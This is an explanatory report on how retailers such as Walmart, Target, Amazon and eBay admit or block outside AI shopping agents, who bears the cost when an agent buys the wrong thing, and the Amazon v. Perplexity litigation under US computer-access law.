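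An Agent Profile is a separate entry in a customer's Walmart account for each assistant she uses. Walmart compares it to adding an authorised user to a credit card. Purchases by Muse would appear separately from her own, and she could delete the profile at any time. By default she would approve every order, but she could let the agent spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart may still ask her to confirm an order within the limit, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

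The suggested limits suit groceries better than larger purchases such as pushchairs. In Forter's data for the autumn, 72% of agents' orders were under $200. If the limit applies to each order, a customer who chose the highest of Walmart's examples could leave most purchases to the agent, but she would still have to approve a $279 pushchair. Walmart's executives have the weekly shop in mind. In Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), the speaker calls refilling the fridge and replacing the laundry detergent "chores" that agents can put on autopilot.

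The Agent Gateway is a data connection, so agents don't have to click through web pages. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services (Sunil, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*). Walmart tells developers that its ordinary site is slow and error-prone for automated programs. This is a sensible way to win them over, because browser agents placed most of the agent orders in Forter's Cyber Week figures and Walmart has no agreement with many of the companies behind them. Agents identify themselves when they use the Gateway.

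The Gateway also lets an outside agent use a customer's shopping history without seeing all of it. If she usually buys sourdough bread, Walmart will help the agent find that loaf. This partly answers Jassy's objection that horizontal agents lack the customer's records, since Muse could order her usual milk without Meta holding a list of her past purchases. But an agent that asks for her usual milk, bread, nappies and cat food still learns which of each she buys, and the company that runs it may keep that information.

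Under the new terms, agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", may not change her payment method and may see only the information they need for the task. They cannot see her card details. Walmart says it will block agents that break the rules. It also promises that agents will see the same prices as people, with fees shown before purchase.

The rule about intention is the hardest to enforce. Walmart can record that an agent ordered a double pushchair, but it can't see the conversation in which the parent asked for a single one. When the parent taps to approve the order, Walmart has a record that she accepted it, which may be why approval is the default.

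Walmart described the Gateway as a limited, invitation-only beta for companies and developers. It said that Agent Profiles would arrive within a month, and James (2026), in *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*, also reported a launch "sometime in the next month". That month ended on 21 November. No launch seems to have been reported by early December, so the Profiles are best treated as a plan.

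If Walmart builds all of it, the company will keep nearly everything it would keep on its own site, including the account, the order history, the payment, the returns and a view of what the agent searched for. Separate profiles would also keep the agent's visits out of the customer's own browsing record. Walmart gives up the first conversation, in which the customer decided what she needed, and the chance to show her a rain cover before she pays. An agent that gets pushchair listings through a data connection also doesn't receive sponsored listings, unless Walmart finds a way to include them in the data.

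Home Depot has set a simpler condition. Its chief information officer, Angie Brown, said it would admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, and that it was talking to Meta about how Muse should do so, according to PYMNTS. A store needs both facts to match an order with a person. Home Depot leaves the spending limit to the customer and the agent's maker.

### Shopify and Target

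Shopify makes these choices on behalf of millions of shops. In July 2025 it added a notice to the robots.txt file that its software creates for each shop, which lists what automated visitors may do. The notice barred "buy-for-me" agents and any process that completed a payment without a final review step. Programs can ignore a robots.txt file, but the notice set a default for shops whose owners had never thought about agents.

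The default left room for assistants whose users approve each purchase. Axios reported in March 2026 that, according to Shopify, millions of its merchants could sell inside chats such as ChatGPT and Gemini while keeping checkout on their own sites. Shopify also welcomed Muse when it appeared in September (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Muse buys with the user's approval, which is at least close to the review step Shopify had asked for.

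Shopify's interests differ somewhat from its merchants'. It earns from subscriptions and payment processing, so it makes about as much from a pushchair sold through Muse as from one sold directly, while the baby shop loses some contact with the customer. Shopify's defaults also affect the trap described in the previous section, in which two rival baby shops each gain by joining an assistant but both end up poorer. If both shops use Shopify and neither changes its settings, Shopify decides for them whether they join. A platform of that size could in principle use this position to bargain for lower fees or more data, which no single baby shop can do.

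Target works with both ChatGPT and Google's agent. Customers can tag Target in ChatGPT, describe an occasion, and buy the suggested products in a single checkout, according to Wahba. The original Instant Checkout was limited to one item. Target also changed its terms on 22 March 2026 to prepare for Google's agent to buy on customers' behalf, TechSpot reported.

Target's new terms cover what it calls an "Agentic Commerce Agent". Purchases made by an agent the customer has authorised count as "transactions authorized by you". The customer must review the agent's activity and promptly tell both Target and the agent about anything outside the permissions granted. Target does not guarantee that the agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". Customers can withdraw the agent's access in their account settings, according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies'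 terms.

In *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake*, Wilkins treats this clause as a retailer disowning its own product. But the agent runs on Gemini and Google operates it for shoppers, so the clause is more like a shop refusing responsibility for a friend the customer sent with her card. A Target spokesperson told Business Insider that customers could still return purchases as before. Walmart's disclaimer for Sparky, which Wilkins also quotes, deserves the criticism more. Walmart runs Sparky itself, yet it warns that the assistant's answers may be wrong and that Walmart has not verified them.

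### When the agent buys the wrong thing

By default, US law allows an agent's purchase to bind the shopper. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, suggests that purchases by an AI agent can be valid, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms.

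Under Section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the deal if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, provided that she reports it promptly and returns the goods unused. A parent who types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated checkout might qualify. It is much less clear that she would qualify if her own agent ordered 11 pushchairs, because she did not make the error and the automated system she was using was not the shop's. A confirmation screen weakens her claim further by giving her a chance to correct the order, so it protects the store as well as the shopper.

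Card rules also depend on whether the customer gave authority. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is "unauthorised" only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority from her. For debit cards and bank transfers, if a customer gives someone her card or login, federal rules treat that person's payments as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. If courts treat an AI agent like a person she lent the card to, she will usually bear the cost when it buys something foolish. Target seems to have chosen the phrase "transactions authorized by you" to settle that point in its favour before it reaches court. A bank or a court might still find that a purchase outside the permissions she gave was unauthorised.

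Lawyers expect these disputes to begin with evidence about who acted and on whose behalf. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that many apparent contract problems are really problems of identity and authority that arose earlier in the transaction. Walmart's separate profiles and Mastercard's tokens supply some of that evidence, as does Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which has the shopper sign a digital record of what she authorised. But these records don't determine who pays for a mistake. In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar quotes a critic who finds the protocols "dangerously low on commercial terms", and he reads Target's new clause as a store filling the gap on its own. Mastercard asks whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the shopper is responsible when an agent buys the wrong pair of briefs, and says it is still building the standards that would answer that question.

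Until they exist, the outcome depends mostly on the kind of mistake.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|
| The store's data was wrong, such as a single pushchair listed as a double | The store, which must take it back or put it right |
| The agent chose badly and the goods can go back | The store pays to handle the return; the shopper loses time and perhaps postage |
| The agent chose badly and the goods can't go back | The shopper, unless the agent's maker compensates her |
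| A thief took control of the agent or the account | The store or the card issuer, under the usual fraud rules |

For most goods, then, the store's returns policy matters more than any clause about agents. Walmart says customers can use its normal returns process if an agent doesn't act as they intended, and Target's position has much the same effect for anything it would take back anyway. The two could differ over fresh food and other goods that can't be resold. In those cases the shopper could instead make a claim against the company that made the agent. OpenAI's terms of use have limited its liability to $100 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is greater, so she could recover the price of a pushchair from OpenAI only if she could prove the fault and had paid enough in subscriptions.

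Under rules that predate shopping agents, card networks generally leave the store with the loss from online fraud unless the card's issuer has verified the buyer, for example with a code or a fingerprint. Stores therefore have a financial reason to prefer agents that make the buyer pass a security check, as ChatGPT Wallet does, over agents that type in a saved card number.

The hardest mistakes to deal with are those that no check would catch. In Visa's test, for example, some agents bought a television that didn't suit the shopper's games console. The shop had described the television accurately, the card was valid, and a shopper who didn't know that the specification mattered would have approved the purchase. The rules about authority don't help her, and she can only return the television. The shop then pays for a mistake that it didn't make and couldn't have prevented, because the conversation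 took place in another company's app.

Stores that admit agents may therefore face more returns, and agents could add to them by making returns easier. In a Salesforce survey cited by EMARKETER, 68% of shoppers worldwide were interested in agents that help with returns and exchanges. An agent could save a parent an afternoon by ordering three pushchairs for her to try in her car, then booking the collection of the two she doesn't want. All three orders would be authorised and both returns would be within policy, so Target's clause would not protect it from the cost of the returns.

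## How and why platforms block outside agents

A store that doesn't want those returns, or doesn't want agents at all, can try to keep them out. Blocking is any step a site's owner takes to stop an automated visitor from reading its pages, signing in or buying. The visitor may be a crawler, which reads public pages without an account and copies information such as the price of a pushchair, or a buying agent, which signs in as a customer and acts in her account. If Amazon blocks only OpenAI's crawlers, ChatGPT can't look up today's Amazon price, though an agent could still place the order. If it blocks only the agents, ChatGPT can find the price, but the shopper has to buy the pushchair herself.

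### What each kind of block can stop

The easiest way to block an agent is to add a few lines to the site's robots.txt file. Each rule names a visitor and the pages it may not visit. The rule works only if the visitor has its own name and its maker chooses to obey. Crawlers from large companies usually meet both conditions. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explained that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no name of its own to put in a rule.

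Terms of use are a contract between the store and the customer, so they apply to the agent only through the customer. According to ConductAtlas, Amazon's terms license its services for personal, non-commercial use and prohibit data mining and the collection of product listings, descriptions or prices. A customer who breaks the terms can lose their account. But Amazon would gain little by expelling a customer whose agent has just made a purchase, so the terms matter mainly as grounds for other steps.

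A site can interrupt an agent's purchase with software that looks for signs of a program at work, then refuses the page or shows a warning. TechSpot reported that when Muse tries to shop at Amazon, a pop-up appears stating that Amazon has not authorised the AI. Telling agents from people is difficult. Suppose one visit in 1,000 comes from an agent, and a detector catches 90% of agents but also wrongly flags one person in 1,000. In a million visits, it would stop 900 agents and about 1,000 people, so more than half of those it stopped would be people.

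*Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) points out that some sites block agents on purpose, while others block them because they mistake them for scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk). So if Muse cannot check out at a shoe brand's site, the brand may not have decided to refuse it.

When an agent runs in its maker's cloud, a site sees the service but not the person using it. If one Muse user commits fraud, a site that can recognise only Muse must either tolerate her or block every Muse user. Cloudflare, which sells security tools to websites, described this problem in a November 2026 paper. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reported that Cloudflare's customers can now act against a single account behind a shared agent, using what the company calls a Hashed User ID.

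A store can also ask an agent's maker to keep the agent off the store's site. This takes only a letter and works completely if the maker agrees, since the maker decides where its agent may go. According to Transport Topics' *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability*, Amazon says Perplexity complied with its first request but refused a later one about the Comet browser. Meta refused as well.

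A lawsuit can force an uncooperative agent maker to comply, as Amazon is trying to do with Perplexity. But lawsuits are slow, and if a shopper runs an open-source agent on her own computer, the only person the store can easily sue may be its own customer.

### Amazon's policy since 2025

Amazon began with crawlers, adding six AI-related bots to its robots.txt file in August 2025, including bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who spotted the change, saw it as an attempt to stop AI companies from training models on Amazon's data but thought it came too late, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025).

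In November 2025 Amazon blocked OpenAI's bots. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* names two of them: OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for OpenAI's search engine, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches a live page when a user's question calls for one. OpenAI had just launched its shopping research tool, and TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* reported that ChatGPT had lost access to Amazon's product pages, prices, specifications and reviews. Unlike blocking a training crawler, which affects what future models know, blocking ChatGPT-User affects the answers shoppers get when they ask.

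Amazon is more permissive toward agents that work for its sellers than toward those that work for shoppers. Under the version of its Business Solutions Agreement with marketplace sellers that took effect in March 2026, sellers may use AI agents that identify themselves, follow Amazon's agent policy and stop when Amazon tells them to. Amazon's terms for shoppers also require bots to identify themselves, according to TechSpot, but Amazon still decides whether to deal with an agent's maker. This difference makes commercial sense because an agent that updates a seller's listings helps keep Amazon's catalogue in order, while one that buys for a shopper takes over part of Amazon's relationship with that shopper.

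Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on 20 September 2026, 12 days after its launch. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns and had first asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant entirely, according to Bishop (2026), *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon also complained that Meta had given it no notice, according to James (2026), *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*.

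In October, users reported that Grok, Instinct and OpenAI's dots could not use Amazon either. Elon Musk, whose company owns Grok, responded that maybe he should start a competitor to Amazon, according to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge. Meta made deals with other retailers, including Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. On 10 November, Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) still listed Amazon as blocking agents, although Jassy had told investors two weeks earlier that he expected to work with horizontal agents eventually.

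### eBay, The RealReal and others

eBay changed its user agreement on 20 February 2026. The new terms forbid the use of any "automated means" to reach its services without permission, and they single out "buy-for-me agents" and other AI tools that try to buy without a person checking the order, according to EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*. An agent that stops to let the shopper approve the order escapes the second rule but still needs permission under the first. eBay does give permission to some. It has worked with OpenAI on a trial of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, so that agent is presumably exempt.

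eBay's stated worries are auction manipulation, fraud and mistaken orders, as Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* reports. Auctions make the last of these more serious than in an ordinary shop. If an agent bids $200 for a used pushchair by mistake and the shopper then withdraws, other parents may already have raised their own bids. But eBay itself has long bid automatically on buyers' behalf, up to a maximum they set, so its objection is to automation that it doesn't run or approve. Juan Pellerano Rendón of Swap Commerce, an e-commerce software firm, described the ban as self-protection by a company unsure whether agents will help it. In EMARKETER's *eBay's agent ban signals the next battle in agentic commerce*, he predicted that barriers like this would buy time and then come down.

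The RealReal, which sells second-hand luxury goods, has the most concrete complaint about outside agents. Its customers can hold an item for 20 minutes by putting it in their basket. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that The Verge's reporters had Muse agents hold items for hours so that nobody else could buy them. Few people would have the patience to do this by hand, since keeping one handbag off sale for a day takes 72 holds. Second-hand goods are often one of a kind, so the next customer can't simply buy another. The RealReal responded by making it harder for agents to log in, fill baskets and check out. It could also limit how often one account may hold the same item, which would also stop people who do this by hand and wouldn't affect agents that shop normally.

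Other sites restrict agents to different degrees. Kohl's does not let agents complete purchases, although its chief executive has noticed that shoppers who use agents spend more than average. Chewy and Neiman Marcus block some agents, and Delta Air Lines does not let agents buy tickets. Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents whose makers pay for its data licensing programme. The banks JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab have blocked agents from customers' accounts for security reasons.

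### Amazon's reasons and the replies

**Security.** Amazon alleges that Muse captures customers' credentials, and Meta says the AI model cannot see them. Both can be true, because Meta holds any login stored in its cloud, even if the model never reads it. A thief who broke into Meta's cloud storage could reach saved cards and addresses at many shops at once. The banks' decisions suggest that at least some companies sincerely worry about this, since banks have no sponsored product listings to protect. But a shop can reduce the risk without a ban. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol already lets a shopper link her account to an assistant without sharing her password, and Amazon could require something similar. Amazon also objected to Comet, although Perplexity says that browser keeps credentials on the user's own device.

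Amazon wants agents to announce what they are and who made them. Perplexity replies that an agent is not a bot in the ordinary sense and has "exactly the same permissions you have", a phrase from its blog quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. A person shopping for a relative doesn't have to tell the store, but unlike an agent, that person can't open sixty product pages in a minute or hold an item for a day. Cloudflare's paper says more generally that agents work around the clock and in parallel, while much of the web is designed for visitors who can't.

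Amazon's strongest argument is that agents should identify themselves, because so many of its other complaints depend on identification. A store that knows which visits come from agents can keep them out of a customer's browsing history, compare agents' return rates with people's and trace a disputed order. Identifying the agent also places almost no burden on the shopper. But announcing itself hasn't been enough for a program to gain access. Amazon also blocked ChatGPT-User, which gives its name, holds no customer's password and places no orders.

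Amazon CEO Andy Jassy has complained that outside agents get prices, delivery times and stock wrong, Modern Retail (2025) reported. The errors are real, but Amazon helps cause them by blocking ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information. Without it, ChatGPT has to rely on older or second-hand prices for Amazon's goods. The complaint applies less to a browser agent like Muse, which reads the current price on Amazon's page and pays at Amazon's own checkout.

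Agents' poor choices give platforms a better reason to complain. More than 40% of the shopping trips in Visa's test failed, and when an agent buys the wrong television, the store handles the return. Amazon could compare the return rate on agents' orders with the rate on similar orders placed by people. If agents' orders came back twice as often, Amazon would have a case for charging the agents' makers or blocking the worst agents.

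**Advertisers.** Amazon complains that it has to remove agents' views from advertisers' bills. Those views cost sellers little, at least for sponsored listings, because sellers pay only for clicks. If an agent clicks a sponsored pushchair and buys something else, the seller loses the price of the click, but human shoppers do that too. Agents could still distort the figures that sellers use to set their bids. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could filter out their clicks and views before billing, so the complaint supports requiring identification but does little to support a ban.

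Amazon also argues that a business may choose whether to take part in someone else's service. In its November 2025 statement on Comet, Amazon said this is already how food delivery apps work with restaurants, delivery apps with stores, and online travel agencies with airlines.

### The comparison with food delivery

Food delivery is an odd example for Amazon to choose, because the apps spent years doing the opposite. Grubhub, DoorDash and Postmates listed restaurants that had never agreed to join, took orders from diners and sent couriers to buy the food as ordinary customers. Menus were sometimes out of date, and diners blamed the restaurant for missing dishes or cold food. The restaurants' complaints were much like Amazon's about Muse, in that another company had given them no notice, got details wrong and provided bad service under their name.

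Lawmakers sided with the restaurants. California's Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020 bars delivery platforms from taking orders for a restaurant without an agreement authorising them to do so, and several other states and cities passed similar rules. In December 2024 Grubhub agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and the state of Illinois, which had accused it of, among other things, listing as many as 325,000 restaurants without permission.

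Amazon describes the current rule for delivery apps fairly but leaves out how it came about. That history helps Amazon's case, because legislators who looked at the problem decided that a business should have a say. But a delivery app publishes the restaurant's menu in its own app, adds its own fees and attracts its own diners, which Muse mostly doesn't do. Muse places an order that one customer asked for, at Amazon's price and in her Amazon account. It is more like a friend who collects her takeaway, and no law requires a friend to sign an agreement with the restaurant.

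An agent becomes less like a friend as more people use it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that by late October 2026 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents, and that shopping was by far their main use. A company that sends that many shoppers to a store can influence what they buy there, as a delivery app can.

The airline example suits Amazon better. Nobody disputed that American Airlines had the right to withhold its fares from travel agents, and the airline reversed the policy only because it was losing customers.

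### Amazon's agent in other people's shops

Amazon also uses its own agent to buy from some of the outside shops it lists through Shop Direct. It began testing this feature, called Buy for Me, in April 2025. When a customer taps Buy for Me and confirms an address and card, Amazon's agent fills in the checkout on the shop's site. The shop handles any return, and the customer can track the order in Amazon's app.

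Amazon took many of these listings from shops' public pages without asking. In January 2026 small retailers complained to CNBC and other outlets that they had discovered the programme only when orders came in. Angie Chua, who runs the stationery company Bobo Design Studio and had chosen not to sell on Amazon, noticed orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". She then heard from more than a hundred other businesses in the same position. Some said Amazon had listed goods they had run out of or had never sold, and a paper-goods shop in Virginia received orders for a stress ball it didn't stock. Because the email address belonged to Amazon, the shop also didn't have the customer's own address to contact them later.

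Amazon answered that the programmes were tests that helped customers find brands it doesn't carry and brought those brands extra sales. It said any business could opt out by email and have its products promptly removed. The claim about sales is plausible, because a shop with a tiny share of the market probably wouldn't have received most of its Buy for Me orders otherwise. But that argument applies equally to Muse and Amazon's smaller rivals, and Amazon doesn't accept it as a reason for an agent to enter without asking.

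James pointed out that Amazon was "no stranger to the opt-out approach" when it complained about Meta. The comparison gives a different result on each point.

| What Amazon expects of Meta | What Amazon did with Buy for Me |
|---|---|
| Ask before entering a store | Listed many shops without asking |
| Make the agent's identity clear | Used an email address that pointed to Amazon |
| Leave when the store asks | Promises to remove shops that ask |
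| Give correct prices and stock | Listed some goods that shops did not have |

The charge of hypocrisy against Amazon is only half right. Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse and Meta declined, whereas Amazon says it honours the same request from others. It is consistent on the narrow principle that a store's refusal should be respected. It is inconsistent when it complains that Meta gave no notice and had no authorisation, because most of the shops in Shop Direct could say the same of Amazon. An opt-out rule also favours large companies. Amazon has engineers watching for agents, while a shop with two staff may not know it is listed until an order arrives.

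Amazon runs a program called Amzn-User, which fetches live web pages when, for example, someone asks Alexa a question. Amazon tells website owners that Amzn-User "may not follow all robots.txt directives" because users can initiate its visits. ChatGPT-User does the same job for OpenAI, but Amazon disallows it in robots.txt. Amazon's argument for its own program, that a visit made at a person's request differs from ordinary crawling, is similar to Perplexity's defence of Comet.

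### What the blocks protect

Perplexity offers a simpler explanation for Amazon's conduct, saying in a reply quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results" and upsells than in making shopping easier. Goswami expects retailers to divide along these lines, with companies like Amazon trying to keep people looking at their pages so they can sell ads and pitch extra purchases. Practical Ecommerce also thinks the marketplaces cite security because they want control. Amazon has its own assistant to protect as well, since Alexa for Shopping loses every shopper who settles on Muse.

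The advertising revenue Amazon currently loses to agents is probably too small to justify its public quarrel with Meta. On Black Friday, agents placed about one order in 6,150. If they placed the same proportion of Amazon's orders, and each order took an average share of advertising revenue with it, Amazon would lose about $11 million of its $68.6 billion in annual advertising revenue. The commercial explanation makes sense only if Amazon expects shopping through agents to grow and thinks the habits shoppers form now will be hard to change.

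Like Amazon, Walmart sells advertising and runs its own assistant, but it has invited outside agents in. The same motives could lead the two companies to different decisions, because advertising is a smaller part of Walmart's business and Walmart has more to gain from shoppers who would otherwise start at Amazon. Still, Walmart's decision shows that a large store can manage the security risks well enough to try, which makes it harder for Amazon to treat those risks as prohibitive.

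Stores refuse outside agents for several reasons at once, and outsiders can tell these reasons apart only by seeing what a store does when one of them no longer applies. The table shows what Amazon would do if each motive alone drove its policy.

| Change in the agent | If security and identification are the reason | If advertising is the reason | If protecting Alexa for Shopping is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
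| It identifies itself and never holds a password | Admits it | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Its maker pays a fee that replaces the lost advertising | No effect | Admits it | Refuses it |
| It only reorders goods the shopper has bought before | No effect | May admit it, as few ads are at stake | Refuses it |
| It hands shopping requests to Alexa for Shopping | No effect | Admits it if the shopper still sees ads | Admits it |

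Amazon's actions so far provide only one of these tests, and a weak one. Amazon blocked ChatGPT-User, which identifies itself and holds no passwords. This is evidence that security and identification are not the whole explanation, though Amazon may also not want to give product data to a rival, whatever the rival does with it. No agent that buys for customers seems to have offered Amazon both identification and a safe way to sign in.

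Amazon could also show its priorities by blocking selectively. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's customers can now refuse some agents only on pages that carry ads. A store that cared only about advertising could use a tool like this and leave its other pages open, while one worried about stolen accounts would guard its login and checkout pages much more than its search results. Amazon refuses agents on both kinds of page, so its policy fits either motive.

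Blocking may also be a bargaining position. Nordic Choice left Expedia and came back on better terms, and Jassy talks of finding arrangements with agents that suit both sides. Practical Ecommerce expects marketplaces eventually to admit agents through official connections with identity checks, limits on how often agents can make requests, and possibly payment. If Amazon signs such a deal, the terms will be the best evidence of what it wanted. Terms mainly about logins and identification would support Amazon's account of its reasons, while a requirement to include sponsored listings in the agent's answers would support Perplexity's.

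Platforms that wait for that deal risk losing customers. Dvir Ginzburg, founder of Encore AI, argues in *If you block an AI agent* (2026) that agents stop sending customers to stores that refuse them. He has an interest in stores admitting agents, and Amazon is better placed than most stores to ignore his warning because so many shoppers go to it directly.

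## Whose permission an agent needs

Amazon has been seeking a court order to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site since November 2025. If a parent signs in to Amazon in Perplexity's Comet browser and tells its assistant to buy a pushchair, the assistant has her permission but not Amazon's. A judge has to decide whether the parent or Perplexity is accessing Amazon's computers and, if it is Perplexity, whether her permission is enough.

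In August 2026 a federal appeals court found that when a shopper uses Perplexity's agent on Amazon, the shopper is probably the one accessing Amazon's systems. That was enough to decide the appeal, so the court did not rule on whether Perplexity would need Amazon's permission as well as the shopper's.

### The case so far

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon said it first detected Comet's agent in August 2025 and accused Perplexity of releasing new versions of the browser to evade detection.

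Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant until the court decides the case. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause it harm that money can't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, she found the question close but held that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if the customer had given permission.

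The order was due to take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), but before it did, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

When the appeal was argued in June, the judges disagreed mainly about what to compare the facts to. Judge Eric Tung said one way to see the case was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said a 1986 law was "not really built" to deal with AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, Stockopedia reported.

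The panel cancelled the injunction on 4 August and sent the case back to the trial court. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon petitioned on 18 August for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges, according to Yona (2026). It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, according to Mealey's' *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction Ruling* (2026). The standard matters because appeals judges normally defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, and how far Perplexity controls the assistant is partly a question of fact. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the petition, saying the panel had failed to credit the evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing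 in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court rejected the petition on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Meta's Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the statement was about which computers contact Amazon, Amazon is disputing the fact on which the August ruling depends. Constantin also notes that Amazon now relies more on contract law and less on hacking law. No ruling on the amended complaint seems to have been reported by early December.

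### How Comet reaches Amazon

Comet is a browser that runs on the shopper's own computer, like Google Chrome. When the parent asks it to find a pushchair, her browser requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends the page to her laptop. Comet's assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model chooses the next step, such as opening the third listing. The servers send that instruction back to the laptop. The assistant then clicks in her browser, which requests the next page from Amazon. This repeats until the pushchair is in the basket.

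Amazon receives each request from a customer's browser that is already signed in. It wanted Perplexity to identify the assistant in the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. This would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, and Perplexity declined.

Messages therefore pass between the laptop and Amazon, and between the laptop and Perplexity, but never directly between the two companies.

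### Why the court said the shopper enters

Under the CFAA, it is an offence to access a computer intentionally without authorisation and obtain information by doing so. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year from such access can sue. As SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets it out, the panel's argument went as follows:

1. To access a computer is to enter it, or to enter a part of it such as a file or database.
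2. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the assistant is a tool.
3. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's.
4. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers.
5. So the person who enters is the shopper, with the assistant's help.

"Whoever" includes companies under the definition the court cited, so it can cover Perplexity even if the tool Perplexity uses is not a person. The distinction between persons and tools therefore doesn't settle whether the shopper or Perplexity is using the tool. To decide that, the court relied on the route the messages take and on what Perplexity's servers do.

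Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser's autofill feature, which types in a saved address for the user, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the assistant around the store, so Perplexity should be responsible for what the assistant does. Amazon's argument is stronger, since autofill enters an address that the user has already supplied, while Comet's assistant may open a listing that the parent has never heard of. But Perplexity can direct a visit without entering the store itself, just as a friend on the phone can tell her which aisle to try without being in the shop.

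The court also supported the narrower reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve true ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. The rule is relevant because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. If Perplexity broke into Amazon's computers each time a customer used Comet, the customer helped it do so, and the court doubted that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. This is the most persuasive part of the opinion because it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the software.

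The panel should have answered the California claim more fully. CDAFA also covers a person who causes a computer "to be accessed", and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. When Perplexity's servers send the assistant a command to press "add to basket", they arguably cause input to Amazon's computers, even though the click takes place on the parent's laptop. The panel accepted that the California definition may be broader but held that the question is still who accesses the site or causes the access, and it again identified the user. But the parent's request doesn't rule out Perplexity as a cause, because two people can cause the same event.

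Amazon also had little evidence of harm. It argued that the assistant might not pick the best product or price for a shopper, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The panel found this too abstract, since shoppers who chose to use the assistant would blame the assistant. Amazon's cybersecurity evidence didn't convince the panel either. A platform with better evidence of stolen logins or wrong orders might fare differently.

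McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents, and welcomed the reversal. But the panel decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. Amazon's original claims continue in the trial court, as HaystackID noted, and further evidence could change the description of Comet on which the ruling depends.

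### Earlier cases about permission

The strongest precedent for Amazon was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social network accounts in one place. Facebook users gave it access to their accounts, and it used that access to send invitations through Facebook. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and carried on. The court held that the users' permission no longer protected Power Ventures once Facebook had sent the letter.

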